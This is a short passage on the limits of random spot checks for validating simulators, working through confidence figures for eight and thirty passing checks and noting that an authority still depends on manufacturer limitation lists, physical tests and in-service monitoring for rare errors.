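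Such checks would mainly catch simulators that are often wrong. If all eight random checks succeed, the simulator could still be outside its tolerance in up to 31% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. A simulator that fails in one scenario in a thousand would pass even 30 checks 97% of the time. For rare errors, an authority therefore still depends on the manufacturer's list of limitations, targeted physical tests and monitoring in service.
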